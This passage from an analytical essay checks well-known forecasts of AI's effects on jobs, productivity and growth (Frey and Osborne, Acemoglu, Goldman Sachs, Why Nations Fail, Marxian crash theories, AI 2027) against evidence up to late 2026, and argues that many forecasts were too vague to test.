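| Broady and colleagues | 2019–24 | −3% | +8% in low-risk occupations |

Losing 47 percent of jobs in twenty years would mean losing about a quarter every decade. Handel found that occupations shrinking that fast between 1999 and 2018 held only 9 percent of American jobs in 1999. As a forecast of job losses, the 47 percent figure was far too high for its first decade.

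Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", though they also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". A fairer test is whether they ranked occupations correctly, with the riskier ones growing more slowly. The riskier occupations did grow more slowly, but only slightly, and being in the high-risk group explained about 1 percent of the variation in job growth between occupations. The older division of work into routine and non-routine tasks did much better. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent in five years, while other kinds grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for that difference, Frey and Osborne's scores did not help explain job growth. These results support task-based theory but count against its most famous forecast.

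The averages in the last row of the table are fragile because each occupation counts equally, however few people work in it. The high-risk group contains both the largest decline, telemarketers (down 51 percent), and the largest gain, models (up 131 percent). Without models, the group would have averaged a decline of about 6 percent, the same as the medium-risk group. The 70 occupations also don't represent the whole economy, because Broady and colleagues chose them from the top and bottom of a ranking by use of Microsoft's Copilot.

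Frey and Osborne also misjudged which workers would be exposed. They expected creative and social skills to limit automation, and gave writers and authors a 4 percent chance of being automated. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), their risk scores fall as an occupation's wage rises (a correlation of −0.56), while a 2018 measure of exposure to AI rises with the wage (+0.54). Fortune (2023) reported that, ten years on, Frey and Osborne were asking whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects.

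Official projections provide a baseline that uses no theory of AI. The BLS projected that the occupations Handel studied would grow by 7.8 percent from 2008 to 2018, and they grew by 7.5 percent. But this accuracy came partly from errors that cancelled out. The BLS expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 3 percent and it fell by 41 percent, while customer service jobs grew almost twice as fast as projected.

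### The exposure scores of 2023

Eloundou and her colleagues rated which tasks a language model could speed up, but they did not predict job losses. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call these ratings "signals, not forecasts" and complain that other people have used them to predict job losses.

The ratings predicted well who would use AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares them with actual use of Claude in 756 occupations and finds a correlation of 0.64, so they account for about two-fifths of the variation. The overall level of exposure is much less reliable. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues repeated the ratings with three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

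This year, evidence on jobs has moved closer to what the exposure scores predicted. Anthropic's researchers found no noticeable increase in unemployment among exposed workers in data up to early 2026. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. In their November 2025 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the relative fall in employment for young workers in exposed occupations at 16 percent, up from 13 percent in their earlier estimate.

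*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, tracks people by what they studied, so it captures effects that comparisons of programmers' pay miss. Among graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

Other studies find no clear effect of AI on employment. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups. Yale Budget Lab researchers wrote for the think tank Brookings that the mix of occupations had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and their October 2026 update still showed no clear effect, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs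 Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results can all be true. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects and their employment rate fell by 5 points, the rate for all graduates would fall by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. The cause is disputed. Brookings also describes research by Iscenko and Millet finding that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. That timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits AI.

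A single score is also a weak basis for predicting unemployment. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a decade's worth of exposure scores, including Frey and Osborne's, against state unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020. The scores barely agreed with one another, and none predicted unemployment well. Adding a combination of them to education, skills and region explained an extra 18 percent of the variation. But Frank and colleagues built the combination knowing the outcomes, so it still needs testing on later years.

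### Acemoglu against Goldman Sachs

The two best-known forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are far apart. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66 percent in total over ten years, and GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 percent once firms invest in response. That GDP gain is a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. In March 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could add about 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, and raise world GDP by 7 percent.

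American output per hour rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. To estimate how much AI could have contributed, a forecaster must decide how fast productivity would have grown without it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives three growth rates that could serve as the baseline.

| Assumed growth without AI | Left over for AI | Goldman Sachs (1.5) misses by | Acemoglu (0.1) misses by |
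|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (2007 to 2019) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2.2% (since 1947) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 2.3% (since late 2019) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Acemoglu is closer on two of the three baselines and Goldman Sachs on the other. None of the rows proves much, because things other than AI affect productivity and the last baseline includes several years of AI use. The data are also too noisy to test Acemoglu's forecast. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the first estimate for the same year, which was later revised by 0.3 points, more than twice the yearly effect he predicted.

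The Goldman Sachs forecast is hard to score for another reason. Its ten-year period starts only after businesses have widely adopted AI. Goldman Sachs based the forecast on electric motors and personal computers, which raised productivity once about half of American businesses had them. A quarter of firms use AI according to the Census survey, but more than half do according to spending data, so the ten years may or may not have begun, depending on the measure.

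Acemoglu's inputs are easier to check than his result. He expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by the end of 2025 people were already using AI to help with 5.7 percent of work tasks. Multiplying that share by Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.8 percent, more than he forecast for the whole decade. The comparison favors AI, since help with a task may save little time and workers may keep the time they save. Still, he clearly underestimated how fast AI would spread.

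AI has so far added to GDP mostly through construction. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. Most of the money went on imports. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Acemoglu's GDP figures imply a gain of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percent two and a half years into his forecast, which is very near Furman's first number. But Acemoglu meant firms investing because AI had made them more productive, whereas Furman was measuring spending on buildings and chips, so the similar size is poor evidence that Acemoglu was right about the mechanism.

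### China and *Why Nations Fail*

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson warned that China's growth would lose momentum, probably once the country reached middle-income living standards. They argued that lasting growth needs innovation, that innovation threatens people in power, and that a ruling party without real opponents will eventually block it.

China's official growth rate fell from above 9 percent in 2011 to about 5 percent in 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have produced a forecast that was much too high, so the warning was more accurate than the trend about direction. But the slowdown doesn't favour institutional theory over growth models, which also predict that a country slows as it catches up. In 2014 Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers predicted a slowdown on purely statistical grounds, since very fast growth rarely lasts in any country. Growth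 has slowed but not run out, and income per person has roughly doubled since the book appeared.

The book's reasoning does worse on AI. Chinese laboratories produce the best open-weight models and trail the American leaders by a few months, in the sort of disruptive technology that a state like China's was supposed to stifle. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Soviet Union suggests a possible answer. The Soviet economy grew quickly for decades because the state poured resources into favoured industries, and the country launched the first satellite in 1957, well before its economy stagnated. China's AI models could be a similar achievement. But almost any Chinese success could be explained this way, and because the forecast of stagnation has no date, it can't be proved wrong until China has become rich.

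### The AI crash and the slow economy

Some Marxists expected overinvestment in AI to end in a crisis, and in the autumn of 2026 AI shares fell sharply. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026) reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

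A fall of this size is a weak test, because the Nasdaq fell at least 10 percent from a peak in most years between 2018 and 2025. If that happens in three years out of five, anyone who predicts such a fall within three years has a 94 percent chance of being right (1 − 0.4³).

Timcke also predicted something more drastic, the destruction of capital. Marx distinguished real capital, such as machines, from "fictitious capital", such as shares, which are claims on future profit. The autumn fall was in the price of these claims. Evidence for Timcke's prediction would be abandoned half-built data centres, bankrupt laboratories, or a steep fall in spending on chips, but AI investment was still very strong in the third quarter. Corporate profits had also risen in both of the previous quarters, which is a problem for Marxists who expect a falling rate of profit to set off the crisis. Part of Timcke's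 mechanism is visible, since Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and about returns on AI spending, though they were also worried about the midterm elections.

Aaron Benanav, a historian and social theorist close to Robert Brenner, made a different kind of Marxian argument in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He held that automation had little to do with the weak demand for labour, which he attributed to slow economic growth after too many countries had built too much factory capacity. His best evidence was that output per worker wasn't rising fast, as it should have been if machines were quickly replacing people.

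Benanav's account still fits American factories. Since late 2019 manufacturing output has grown by 0.1 percent a year and output per hour by 0.3 percent, compared with a long-run rate of 2.0. His account fits the rest of the economy less well, because output there has lately grown with hardly any extra hours. A labour force that has almost stopped growing could also explain that, so this growth doesn't refute him. He was writing before chatbots, and he was right that automation had not caused a jobs crisis by 2020.

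### Forecasters without a grand theory

The last 18 months of AI forecasts complicate Tetlock's research, which suggested that people who draw on many sources forecast better than people with one big idea. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting world events) with what happened. Several of the questions came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he had joined.

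| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
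| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, slightly. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

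The last row of the table matters most for the economic theories. The superforecasters tend to expect roughly what has happened before, which worked badly for a technology that was improving exponentially but well for an economy that changes slowly. Todd admits to a related mistake about benchmarks, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so an equal step from 10 percent leads to 20, not 12.

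The rows amount to fewer than six independent tests, because one faster trend in AI progress pushed up nearly all the scores at once. Todd also argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, which gives him some reason to notice other people's caution. He does report his own errors, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, made bolder predictions than almost any other forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they had raised to about 75 percent by July. At 75 percent, a change they expected to take a year takes 16 months. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It put the largest AI company's annualized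 revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Forecasts that could not fail

| Forecast | Deadline | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne on jobs | "Perhaps a decade or two" | 47% of jobs at high risk |
| Acemoglu on productivity | Ten years | 0.66% |
| Goldman Sachs on productivity | Ten years from wide adoption | 1.5 points a year |
| *Why Nations Fail* on China | None | None |
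| Timcke on the AI boom | None | None |
| Benanav on labour demand | None | None |

Unlike the task and growth forecasters, the institutional and Marxian forecasters covered here gave no numbers. Vague warnings also seem more accurate in hindsight than they were, because people remember the analyst who warned of a crash just before it happened and forget those who had given the same warning every year since 2023.

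Business leaders can be vague too. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, worried that this year's graduates "could" face their highest unemployment rate in years. Fairlie and Wu found no such spike, but because he said "could", he was not strictly wrong. Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That forecast has a number and comes due in 2030, but testing it requires an agreed list of which jobs count.

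An undated forecast can usually be rewritten so that it can be proved wrong. Timcke's, for example, might be restated as a 60 percent chance that the combined yearly capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft falls by at least a third from its peak before the end of 2029. All four companies publish their capital spending, and a fall in their share prices alone would not count.
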